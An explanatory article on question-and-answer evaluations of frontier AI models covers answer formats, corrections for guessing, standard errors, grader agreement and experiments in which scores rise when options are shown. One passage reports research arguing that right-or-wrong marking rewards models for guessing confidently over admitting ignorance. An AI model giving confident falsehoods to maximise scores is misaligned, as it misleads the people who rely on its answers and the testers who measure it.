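# Question-and-answer tests for frontier AI: multiple choice, open-ended formats and the lessons of early use

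## What a question-and-answer test is, and the formats in use

A question-and-answer test puts a fixed set of questions to an AI model and scores each reply. The models are mostly large language models, programs that take in a text (the prompt) and continue it piece by piece. Question sets range from about a hundred questions to more than ten thousand, and a program or a second language model usually scores the replies. Companies use the results to compare models. Government institutes and the companies' own safety teams also use them to estimate whether a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its day) has knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

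Testers like the method because it is quick, inexpensive and broad, and because they can track progress by putting the same questions to later models. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), a government testing body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, described its question sets as "broad but shallow tools" that give a first indication of what a model can do in a field and point human experts to areas that need closer study. An early example was a set of 101 microbiology questions, on which the accuracy of language models rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by institute researchers Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, calls these evaluations the institute's broadest and most rapid tool. It adds that a full assessment would always combine them with slower methods, such as longer tasks or controlled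 trials with people.

### One run, from question to average

Each item in such a test consists of one question and whatever the scorer needs, such as a stored correct answer. The tester first turns the item into a prompt. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), the paper that introduced the widely used question set MMLU, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues opened each prompt with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on a named subject. Up to five solved examples followed, then the new question with its options, and finally the word "Answer:".

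A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). In the original MMLU procedure, the researchers compared the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and took the most probable letter as the model's choice, so the model did not have to write anything. Many testers now let the model reason in writing first, which means that a program has to find the letter in its reply. The program used in *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a harder successor to MMLU, searched for the words "answer is" followed by a letter. If that failed, it tried a second pattern, and if that failed too, it picked an option at random, so a reply it could not read was still marked correct about one time in ten.

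Finally the tester averages. Models usually choose their tokens partly by chance, so the same question can draw a good reply in the morning and a poor one in the afternoon. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically collect five replies to each question for this reason. With N questions, k replies to each, and a mark s for every reply, the result is

score = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

where i runs over the questions and j over the replies. Suppose a correct reply earns 1, a partly correct one ½ and an incorrect one 0. If three of five replies to a question are correct, one is partly correct and one is wrong, that question contributes 0.7. With one reply per question and marks of only 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the familiar percentage correct.

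### One laboratory problem in seven formats

The formats differ in how freely the model can answer, and a harmless laboratory problem can illustrate the difference. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA many times. A technician mixes the sample DNA (the template) with an enzyme, chemical building blocks and two short pieces of DNA (primers) that mark the ends of the stretch. A machine heats and cools the mixture in cycles. The technician then runs the product through a gel, where the copies appear as a band.

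In this item, the gel shows no band for the sample, although the positive control worked. The control is a parallel reaction with DNA and primers that the technician knows are good. Both reactions use the same enzyme mix, machine and gel, so the likely causes are the differences between them.

| Format | What the model receives | What it must produce | Who or what scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | The question and four candidate answers | One letter | A program compares letters |
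| Ten options | The question and ten candidate answers | One letter | A program compares letters |
| Multiple-response | The question and several statements | The exact set of true statements | A program compares sets |
| Each option judged separately | The question and one candidate answer at a time | "True" or "false" for each | A program checks that every verdict is right |
| Cloze | The question alone | Nothing; the tester reads off probabilities | A program takes the likeliest option |
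| Short answer | The question alone | A few words or a number | A program, or a language model that has the stored answer |
| Open-ended | The question alone | Usually a paragraph or more | An expert or a language model, with written marking guidance |

In the four-option version the model has to pick the most likely cause from this list:

- (A) The enzyme has lost its activity.
- (B) The sample DNA contains a substance that blocks the reaction.
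- (C) The machine never reached the right temperature.
- (D) The gel contains no dye.

The stored answer is B. The wrong options, known as distractors, all name something that the control shares. Guessing at random, with no knowledge of PCR, gives B one time in four. A model can also reach B every time by eliminating A, C and D because the control worked, without having to think of an inhibiting substance unprompted.

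Using ten options lowers the chance of a lucky guess to one in ten. It also makes the item harder to write, because all nine distractors have to be wrong. A writer might add "The primers do not match the target" here, for example, and spoil the item, because that is another likely cause. Wang and colleagues had this problem when they built MMLU-Pro. They had GPT-4-Turbo write the additional options and Gemini-1.5-Pro look for distractors that might be correct, and human experts then removed the ones that were. As a result, only 83% of the MMLU-Pro questions have all ten options, and the average is 9.47.

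A multiple-response question can have several correct answers. The PCR item might list five statements: the sample DNA has broken down; the primers do not match the target; the enzyme no longer works; the gel contains no dye; the temperature is too high for the sample's primers to attach. The first, second and fifth are plausible causes, and the model earns the mark only if it selects exactly those three, with no partial credit. Five statements allow 32 different selections, so blind guessing rarely succeeds. The format is less common than single choice but still in use. *MMDM* (2026), a question set on decision making, has 633 multi-select questions and 4,112 single-select ones.

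The tester can also keep the options but stop the model from comparing them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, call this multiple choice verification. The model sees the PCR question with a single option, such as "The enzyme has lost its activity", and answers true or false. It then judges each of the other options in the same way, without seeing the earlier ones. It earns the mark only if it accepts the right option and rejects all the others, so eliminating weak options no longer helps. They think adding "none of the above" or allowing several correct options has much the same effect, because the model must then assess every option on its own merits.

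Cloze scoring, which goes back to a readability test of 1953, hides the list altogether. The model receives only the question, and the tester calculates how probable each option's text would be as the continuation. That probability is a product, with one factor for each token:

P(option | question) = Πₜ P(tokenₜ | question, earlier tokens of the option)

The option with the highest value counts as the model's answer. Each additional token multiplies the product by a number no greater than one, so long options tend to score lower unless the tester corrects for length. The original MMLU procedure also uses probabilities, but its prompt lists all the options, and the tester compares only the probabilities of the four letters. Chandak and colleagues point out that cloze scoring is hard to reconcile with current models, which perform well partly because they write out their reasoning before answering.

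A short-answer question has no options and one correct answer of a few words or a number. The PCR item has several good answers, so its writer would have to add a fact, such as that the control used the same primers as the sample, and then ask which single component is still suspect. The reference answer, the stored text with which the scorer compares the reply, would be "the template DNA". Not every existing multiple-choice question works without its options. Chandak and a co-author reviewed the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and agreed on only 126 that were specific enough to answer without the options and had a single correct answer.

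Even then, a program that looks for identical text would reject "the DNA sample". Answer matching instead gives a second language model the question, the reference answer and the reply, and asks only whether the two answers mean the same. The instructions that Chandak and colleagues wrote for this grader let a reply contain more information than the reference but not less, so "Labrador" is accepted when the reference is "dog". Numbers may differ by less than 1%. Under these rules, "the template DNA, probably degraded" passes and "one of the ingredients" fails. The grader needs little or no knowledge of biology. In what researchers usually call LLM-as-a-judge, the grader has no reference answer, so it needs that knowledge to work out whether the reply is correct.

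An open-ended question gives the model the most room: "A PCR gives no band although the positive control worked. Name two likely causes and say how you would check each." At the UK institute replies to such questions typically run to between 100 and 400 words. Many different replies could be good, so no single reference answer will do, and the item comes with marking guidance instead. For the PCR question this might read:

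- Correct: names two causes peculiar to the sample's reaction (degraded or missing template, an inhibitor, unsuitable primers, a temperature wrong for those primers) and gives a workable check for each, such as diluting the sample to weaken an inhibitor.
- Partly correct: names only one such cause with a check, or two without checks.
- Incorrect: names no such cause, or blames only something the control shares, such as the enzyme.

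An expert can apply this guidance, and so can an automated grader, which is a language model that scores replies. Under the sample instructions that Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen published, the grader reasons first and then gives one of four grades: C for correct, P for partly correct, I for incorrect and N for no answer, which covers refusals. The grader must not credit anything outside the guidance, but it should accept different wording of the same point. Automated grading in 2026 still works in much the same way. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of molecular-biology design, GPT-6 Astra scored ten tasks against written criteria, and the researchers had Claude Mythos 5.1 grade them too to see how far the two models agreed.

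### Where the question sets came from

According to Chandak and colleagues, Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916 as a fast and objective substitute for marking essays, but later warned against standardized tests built on them. AI researchers adopted the format for much the same reason as schools. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) traces its use in machine comprehension to MCTest (2013), a collection of 660 children's stories with four-option questions, where the fixed list of answers let researchers avoid the ambiguity of free text.

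MMLU followed in 2020 with 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them from free sources, including practice questions for the American medical licensing examination. Hendrycks and colleagues decided against testing free text because it was "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and had no standard measure. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, against 25% for guessing and an estimated 89.8% for experts. By early 2024 the leading models all scored 86% to 87%, which made the test nearly useless for telling them apart. Wang and colleagues responded with MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines. They removed 5,886 MMLU questions that most of a panel of eight small models could answer and added harder problems from other collections.

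*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA as a set of 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. Experts in the field answered 65% correctly, while skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly after spending more than half an hour per question with unrestricted web access. The Diamond subset contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

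The set that bears most directly on safety is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced its 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts 1,273 questions in the biology part and 408 in the chemistry part, which leaves 1,987 for cybersecurity. A public list of questions about how to make a weapon would help an attacker, so the writers used a proxy and asked about knowledge that precedes the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or is a component of it.

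Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but they do not take a high score as proof that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Developers still use the set with similar caution. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives a result on the 408 chemistry questions and notes that a forced-choice test does not directly establish a difference in practical capability for misuse.

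### Easy scoring or the original task

Chandak and colleagues formalise the problem by giving every question Q a set of correct answers, A(Q). An open-ended question asks the model for any reply R in A(Q), and the scorer has to decide whether R belongs to that set. For the PCR item, the set contains several different causes, each of which a model can phrase in many ways. Multiple choice takes one answer a from the set, adds distractors w₁ to wₙ from outside it, and asks the model which one is a. Only one reply is then acceptable, so a few lines of code can score it.

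In a multiple-choice test, however, the model only has to tell the right answer from wrong ones, not produce it. A technician whose gel comes out empty has no list of four causes to choose from. People also rarely ask language models multiple-choice questions. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of conversations that users had shared online, in which requests of this type made up 7.2% of the tasks. This is roughly why the UK institute came to rely more on open-ended questions, which resemble real use and give the model no options to rule out.

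But removing the options shifts the difficulty to scoring. The scoring guidance may omit a cause that a good technician would accept, and two experts may read it differently. An automated grader may give credit to a wrong answer because it is fluently written. Multiple-choice scores may also still be useful, even though the task is different. If models ranked in the same order and lost about the same number of points whenever the options were removed, multiple choice would be good enough for most purposes. The choice between formats therefore depends on how much the options alter the result and how closely an automated grader can match a careful human one, both of which researchers can measure.

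## Theory: guessing, precision and agreement between graders

A tester can work out some of the effects of answer options before running a model. Chandak and colleagues distinguish three tasks: producing a correct answer (generation), picking it from a list (discrimination) and judging a single candidate (verification). To compare two tasks, they imagine a perfect solver for one and ask whether it could also do the other. If it could, the first task is at least as hard as the second.

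A model that can always tell whether an answer is correct can also pick the right option from a list, because the tester can show it each option in turn and take the one it accepts. But a model that can only pick relies on one of the options being right, so it can't verify a single answer such as "The enzyme has lost its activity", because it has nothing to compare it with. Picking is therefore never harder than verifying, and is usually easier.

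Whether producing an answer is harder than verifying one depends on how many correct answers there are. If there is only one, a perfect producer can verify any candidate by comparing it with the answer it produces. Using a perfect verifier to produce an answer is much harder, because the tester would have to submit one string of text after another until the verifier accepted one, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length.

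When a question has many correct answers, the order can reverse. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where a larger board is easier to hit although its exact edge may be hard to draw. If S is the set of all possible strings and A the set of correct ones, random guessing takes |S|/|A| attempts on average to find a correct string, so production gets easier as A grows. The PCR question from the laboratory example also has many correct answers. Most technicians can name one plausible reason for an empty gel, but judging an unusual one, such as a contaminant they have never come across, takes more knowledge. However, verification does not always get harder as A grows. There are infinitely many odd numbers, but checking whether a number is odd only requires looking at its last digit.

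An open-ended question is therefore not necessarily harder than a multiple-choice one. A short-answer question with a single correct answer is at least as hard as its multiple-choice version, but a question with dozens of good answers may be easier. For example, a model can answer the open-ended PCR question by suggesting degraded DNA, while the four-option version requires it to recognise the blocking substance. These relations hold only for perfect solvers and don't show how large the differences are. Estimating how many points the options add to a model's score requires an assumption about what the model does when it doesn't know the answer.

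### The guessing floor

The simplest assumption is that the model answers every question it knows correctly and picks at random on the rest. If it knows a share k of the questions and each has m options, its expected score is

p = k + (1 − k)/m

A model that knows 40% of the questions scores 0.40 + 0.60/4 = 55% with four options and 0.40 + 0.60/10 = 46% with ten. Solving the equation for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

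k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

After correction for guessing, 55% with four options and 46% with ten both become 40%. On MMLU's four-option questions, GPT-3's 43.9% becomes about 25% and the estimated 89.8% for experts becomes about 86%, which widens the gap between them from 46 points to 61.

Random picking is a poor description of a model that knows something about the subject, though. If a model knows 40% of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on every other question, it guesses between the remaining two and scores 0.40 + 0.60/2 = 70%. The correction is based on a guess among all four options, so it gives 60% instead of 40%.

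Adding options protects the estimate only if the additional distractors are hard to discard. If the model can discard five of ten options, it scores 52% and the corrected figure is 47%, which is tolerable. If it can discard eight, it scores 70% again and the corrected figure is 67%, which is less accurate than with four options.

The correction can also underestimate what a model knows. Good distractors are often based on a common mistake, and a model that shares the mistake will choose the wrong option more often than chance. If it chose wrongly on every question it didn't know, its score would be the 40% it did know, but the corrected figure would be only 20%.

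Multiple-response questions have a much lower guessing floor. A blind guesser judges all n true-or-false statements correctly with probability 1/2ⁿ, or about 3% for five statements. But partial knowledge quickly raises the chance of success. A model that knows three of the five answers and guesses the other two succeeds one time in four, as often as a blind guesser on a four-option question.

The same arithmetic applies when the model judges each option separately. With four options, tossing a coin for each verdict gives the right pattern one time in 16 (6.25%). A model that has learned to expect most options to be wrong can do better without knowing anything about the question. If it accepts each option with probability ¼, it accepts the right one and rejects the other three with probability ¼ × (¾)³, or about 10.5%.

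### What guessing costs in precision

Even where the correction is valid, it has a price. A score from 200 questions is an estimate, and another 200 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen and unlimited population of similar questions, and the average over that population as the thing to estimate. The standard error describes how far the score from one draw typically lies from that average. For n independent questions, each marked 0 or 1, it is

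SE = √( p(1 − p)/n )

and the range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it covers the true value about 95% of the time.

If a model knows 40% of 200 short-answer questions, the standard error of its score is √(0.40 × 0.60/200), or 3.5 percentage points. With four options per question, the model scores 55%, and the standard error of that raw score is also about 3.5 points. But the correction for guessing divides by 0.75, which raises the standard error of the estimate of k to 4.7 points. The tester needs about 367 four-option questions to bring it back to 3.5.

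| Format | Score of a model that knows 40% | Standard error of the estimated 40%, with 200 items | Items needed for a standard error of 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 40% | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Ten options | 46% | 3.9 points | 256 |
| Four options | 55% | 4.7 points | 367 |
| Two options | 70% | 6.5 points | 700 |

The table assumes that the model guesses blindly on multiple-choice questions it doesn't know and never guesses a short answer correctly. For the same precision, the multiple-choice test needs p/(k(1 − 1/m)) times as many questions as the short-answer test. With four options, this factor is 1.4 when the model knows 90% of the answers, 1.8 at 40% and 4.3 at 10%. In the last case, it takes 867 multiple-choice questions to match 200 short-answer ones. Guessing reduces precision most when a model knows little, which makes the first signs of a hazardous skill harder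 to detect.

### What repeated answers buy

More questions are expensive if experts have to write them, and asking the same question again costs only computing time. How much it helps depends on where the variation comes from. Some of it comes from the questions, since a different draw would have been easier or harder for this model. The rest comes from the element of chance in the model's replies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. In Miller's notation, xᵢ is the model's average mark on question i and σᵢ² the variance of its marks around that average. With K answers to each of n questions,

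SE² = ( Var(x) + E[σ²]/K ) / n

so repetition shrinks only the second term.

In the example of the 200 short-answer questions, the total variance per question is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. If half of this is variance between questions and half is variance between repeated answers to the same question, each part is 0.12. Averaging five answers per question reduces the second part to 0.024, and the standard error falls from 3.5 points to 2.7. Unlimited repetition would eliminate the second part and lower the standard error to 2.4 points. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically collect five answers per question, which achieves four fifths of the possible reduction in variance, whatever the split between the two parts.

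Spreading the 1,000 replies over 1,000 different questions would have given a standard error of 1.5 points. A tester who pools five answers to each of 200 questions and treats them as 1,000 independent results will also report 1.5 points, but that figure is wrong because answers to the same question resemble one another. Miller's remedy is to average the answers to each question first, then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages.

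An advantage of multiple choice is that the tester can remove prediction noise without repeating questions, by using the probability the model gives to the correct letter as the mark. This works only if the model answers with a single letter and doesn't write out its reasoning first. In an example of Miller's, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, this method cuts the variance by two thirds, the most that resampling could achieve.

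Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to get rid of the noise. In the same example, now with true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero makes success certain on every question where its chance was above one half, and failure certain on the rest. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions no longer helps. The average can shift too. If the chances of success range evenly from one third to 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%, although the model itself is unchanged.

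The appropriate standard error also depends on the claim being made. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, presents statistical models that separate the sources of variance and estimate how difficult each question is. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which "measures performance on a fixed set of benchmark questions", as the trade outlet ExecutiveGov puts it, from generalized accuracy, which covers a wider population of similar questions. The choice of questions adds no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy, so the standard error in the example with five answers per question would be 1.1 points instead of 2.7. A safety institute should use 2.7 if, as is usually the case, it wants to know about the field its 200 questions represent rather than those questions alone.

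### Related questions and comparisons between models

The formulas so far hold only if the questions are independent. Test writers often produce several questions about one text or laboratory procedure, and a model that misunderstands the procedure may get them all wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, the simple formula gave a standard error that was too small by a factor of nearly two.

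When two models answer the same questions, on the other hand, the tester can gain precision for nothing. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so part of the noise is common to both and cancels in the difference:

SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B )

where r is the correlation between their marks. With standard errors of 3.5 points each, the difference between two models has a standard error of 4.9 points if the tester ignores the pairing and 3.5 if r is 0.5. The same calculation applies to one model that answers the same questions in two formats. Over 200 questions and at the same correlation, a gap of 7 points between formats would just stand out from the noise with pairing, and would not without it.

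Many published rankings do not take this care. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a program for such calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing from the same year, which found that typical evaluation procedures report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the true errors are that much larger, many differences of two or three points between frontier models mean very little.

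### Partial credit and smoother measures

Scoring answers only as 0 or 1 can also hide progress. In the 2023 conference paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that when large models seem to suddenly acquire skills that smaller ones lack, the jump often comes from the scoring. If an answer consists of L tokens, each correct with probability q, and the scorer accepts only a perfect answer, the expected score is roughly q^L. For a five-digit sum with one token per digit, as q rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected score goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%, which looks like a late leap. Over the same steps, the expected number of wrong digits, L(1 − q), falls evenly from 2.5 to 0.5.

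Multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, because a model gets no marks until it gives the right option a higher probability than every distractor, and then it gets full marks. The Brier score avoids this by using the model's probabilities. For each option, it squares the difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), then adds up the squares, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues used it to rescore BIG-Bench tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had seemed to improve abruptly under multiple-choice scoring, and the jumps disappeared. More than 92% of the sudden abilities that an earlier researcher had listed for BIG-Bench occurred under two measures, multiple-choice accuracy and exact text matching.

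Small test sets add to the illusion. On a 200-question test, scores move in steps of half a percentage point, and a model with a true success rate of 0.1% will get every question wrong about 82% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, even the smallest GPT-3 models scored above chance.

Some researchers doubt that scoring explains the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' results on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese examination set, during training. Accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score all improved abruptly once the training loss (the model's average error in predicting text) fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that the results of models trained on addition fell into two clusters even under a continuous measure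 of error. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), questions the criterion that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps across BIG-Bench. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would fall below its threshold, although most readers would call the last step a jump. On this evidence, smoother scoring removes one artificial source of jumps, but some abilities may still arrive abruptly.

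Distractors also make scores harder to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, point out that predicting a larger model's multiple-choice score requires predicting how much probability it will give to the right answer and to a few particular wrong ones. The probability it gives to those wrong answers depends on which ones the question writer happened to include.

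Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen cite the 2023 paper as their reason for including a "partly correct" grade, which can show that a model is close to answering correctly. Partial credit also makes the average slightly more precise. Suppose a model answers 30% of the questions correctly and 20% partly correctly, and each partly correct answer earns half a mark. The average is again 40%, but the variance is 0.19 instead of 0.24, so the standard error over 200 questions is 3.1 points, not the 3.5 that the formula for marks of 0 and 1 would give.

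Half marks make the average harder to interpret. A model can score 40% by half answering 80% of the questions or by fully answering 40%, and failing the rest. If the questions concern steps in a dangerous procedure, these are very different models, so a tester should report the share of answers that received each grade as well as the average. The criteria for a half mark also matter. An answer that gives a dilution of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 900 has only one wrong character but would ruin the experiment, so grading by the number of wrong characters would be far too generous.

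### Penalties for wrong answers

When answers are marked 0 or 1, a model loses nothing by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state formally that if "I don't know" earns zero, it can never maximise a model's expected mark, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Even an answer with a 1% chance of being right is worth 0.01 on average. They think this is one reason models produce confident falsehoods, since developers train and select models for high scores on such tests. Of ten popular evaluations they reviewed, nine used right-or-wrong marking and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score lower on its ten-point scale than a fair answer containing false statements.

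Their proposal is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the prompt, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 and an abstention 0. If the model's chance of being right is c, the expected mark for answering is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t and simplifying leaves c − t, so answering raises the expected score exactly when c is greater than t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

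The old correction for guessing is a special case of this rule, with the threshold set at 1/m for a question with m options. The penalty for a wrong answer is then 1/(m − 1), or a third of a point for four options, and a blind guess scores zero on average. If the model answers every question, its average mark is p − (1 − p)/(m − 1), which equals the correction formula above. As with that formula, a model can still gain by guessing when it can rule out some of the options. If it rules out two of four, it has an even chance of being right, which is above the threshold of one quarter. To discourage such guesses, the tester has to set the threshold at one half or higher.

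Penalties for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model attempts 100 of 200 questions and gets 80 right, while another attempts all 200 and gets 90 right. Without a penalty, the second leads, 45% to 40%. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, the first scores (80 − 20)/200 = 30% and the second (90 − 110)/200 = −10%.

School examiners have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite Indian entrance examinations such as the JEE and NEET, and earlier versions of the American SAT. They note that these tests tell candidates about the deduction in the instructions, and they want the same for models. Without a stated threshold, a model that rarely answers when unsure and one that often does are simply making different trade-offs. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that a fixed penalty in training amounts to a fixed threshold,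 so a model trained with one penalty learns only one balance between answering often and being right.

A tester can write the rule into the prompt. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) did this for 11 frontier models on three question sets. It added "I don't know" as a fifth option to four-option questions and, in at least one condition, stated penalties of up to 100 points. With a penalty of 100, the model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

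In safety testing, however, penalties have a drawback, because a penalised score combines the model's knowledge with its ability to judge that knowledge. Someone who wants to find out whether a model could help an attacker mainly needs to measure the knowledge, and a hesitant model may still have the dangerous information. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen take a simpler approach and report correct answers both as a share of all questions and as a share of those the model attempted. In the example above, the cautious model would get 40% and 80%. The gap between the two figures is a reason to check why the model declined some questions. The cause may be ignorance, a missing tool or a trained refusal.

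### Agreement beyond chance

Without options to choose from, a model can no longer score points by picking one at random, but its replies need a grader, and the grader may be wrong. One way to check is to have a second grader mark the same replies and count how often the two agree. Chandak and colleagues give two reasons why the plain percentage of agreement is misleading. If 70% of the replies are correct, a grader that marks everything correct without reading it will agree with a perfect grader 70% of the time. And a grader that can judge only 60% of the replies and guesses at random whether the rest are correct will agree with a perfect grader 80% of the time on average.

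They use Scott's pi instead, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of agreements. Pₑ is the share expected if both graders marked at random, each giving "correct" marks at the two graders' average rate, c. This gives Pₑ = c² + (1 − c)².

Suppose two graders agree on 90 of 100 replies and each marks 70 as correct. Chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so π = (0.90 − 0.58)/0.42, or about 0.76. If they still agree on 90 but each marks 95 as correct, chance agreement rises to 0.905 and π falls to about −0.05, slightly worse than random marking. The value is this low because each grader rejected five replies and the two never rejected the same one.

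Cohen's kappa, a better-known measure, calculates chance agreement from the proportion of replies each grader marks correct, instead of the average of the two proportions. Chandak and colleagues avoid it because it can give a higher score when one grader is biased. If two graders agree on 80 of 100 replies and each marks 60 as correct, both measures give 0.58. If they still agree on 80 but one marks 50 as correct and the other 70, kappa rises to 0.60 even though one grader is now consistently more lenient, while pi stays at 0.58.

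Neither measure in this form suits marks with a middle grade, because both treat every disagreement as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha lets the tester weight disagreements by their size:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the average observed disagreement and Dₑ the average disagreement expected by chance. With only two grades and two graders it nearly coincides with pi. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen prefer it to plain accuracy because their grades have an order.

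An example with three grades shows the difference. Two graders each mark 50 replies correct, 20 partly correct and 30 incorrect, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Alpha here weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the grades, so correct against incorrect counts 1 and correct against partly correct counts ¼, though other versions of alpha set the distances differently. If all ten disagreements are between correct and partly correct, alpha is 0.93. If all ten are between correct and incorrect, it is 0.74. Pi, which ignores the order of the grades, is 0.84 in both cases.

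A high value still does not guarantee an accurate score, because what matters for the average is the direction of the errors. Suppose that a grader passes a share a of the wrong replies and fails a share b of the right ones. The expected score is then

p = k(1 − b) + (1 − k)a

If k is 40%, a is 10% and b is 5%, the result is 44%. If b is zero and a is 1/m, the expression becomes the guessing formula. A lenient grader therefore inflates an open-ended score just as lucky guesses inflate a multiple-choice score.

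A tester can estimate a and b by asking experts to mark a sample of the replies, but cannot tell from multiple-choice answers how many were guesses, or how many options the model had ruled out before guessing. A model could score 70% on four-option questions by knowing 60% of the answers and guessing blindly on the rest, or by knowing 40% and always narrowing the rest to two options. Many other combinations give the same score. Finding shortcuts in the options does not show how the model reached its answers either, since, as Chandak and colleagues note, a model that sees the whole question need not use them. Theory cannot determine how far real models eliminate options, so testers have to ask the same questions again without the options.

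## Experiments that ask the same questions with and without options

Chandak and colleagues gave models the same questions with and without options to see which scoring method agrees best with a careful check of answers written without options. Raman and colleagues also varied when the model sees the options. In both studies, the options raised scores by much more than blind guessing would, although the size of the effect depends on the model, the subject and the strictness of the scoring.

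### One mathematics test, six scoring methods

Mathematics suits these experiments because a program can check written answers reliably. Chandak and colleagues used the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems whose answers are numbers or short expressions. A rule-based program called MATH-Verify checked whether each written answer equaled the correct one, even in a different notation, and the researchers treated its output as the true results. Other researchers had already written a multiple-choice version of these problems. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The table shows how closely each scoring method agreed with the true results, measured by Scott's pi (agreement beyond chance).

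| Scoring method | What the tested model sees | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | The question | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | The question and all the options | 0.26 |
| Each option judged separately | The question and one option at a time | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as grader, without a reference answer | The question | 0.72 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | The question | 0.97 |
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | The question | 0.98 |

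Multiple choice did badly mainly because the model often picked the right option for problems it failed to solve unaided. This accounted for 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the true result. The model's accuracy without options was about 52%. Together with the pi of 0.26, these figures imply that it scored roughly 76% with options. Blind guessing among four options on the unsolved problems would have produced only 0.52 + 0.48/4 = 64%. Narrowing each of those problems down to two options and guessing between them would be expected to produce 76%.

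Judging each option separately gave almost the right average, about 50%, but a pi of only 0.43, because it often gave credit for the wrong problems. This matters little if a tester only wants an overall score, but a lot if the tester wants to know which steps of a procedure a model can explain. Cloze scoring was almost unrelated to what the model could do.

However, part of the gap between 0.26 and 0.97 comes from the experiment's design. An answer matcher scores the same written replies as MATH-Verify, so a perfect matcher would reach 1. The multiple-choice result comes from a new attempt with a different prompt, and models don't always solve the same problem twice, even in the same format. If half the variance came from chance differences between attempts, as in the earlier example of 200 short-answer questions, pi between two runs of an identical test would be only 0.5. But chance would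 make the model lose about as many problems as it gained, and here the gains outnumbered the losses by almost six to one.

The 0.26 also comes from a single small model, so Chandak and colleagues compared models of several sizes, using the Qwen2.5 series on MATH and the newer Qwen3 series on MMLU-Pro. With multiple choice, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed to have nearly mastered both tests. Without options, even the 32-billion-parameter models answered only about 60% correctly.

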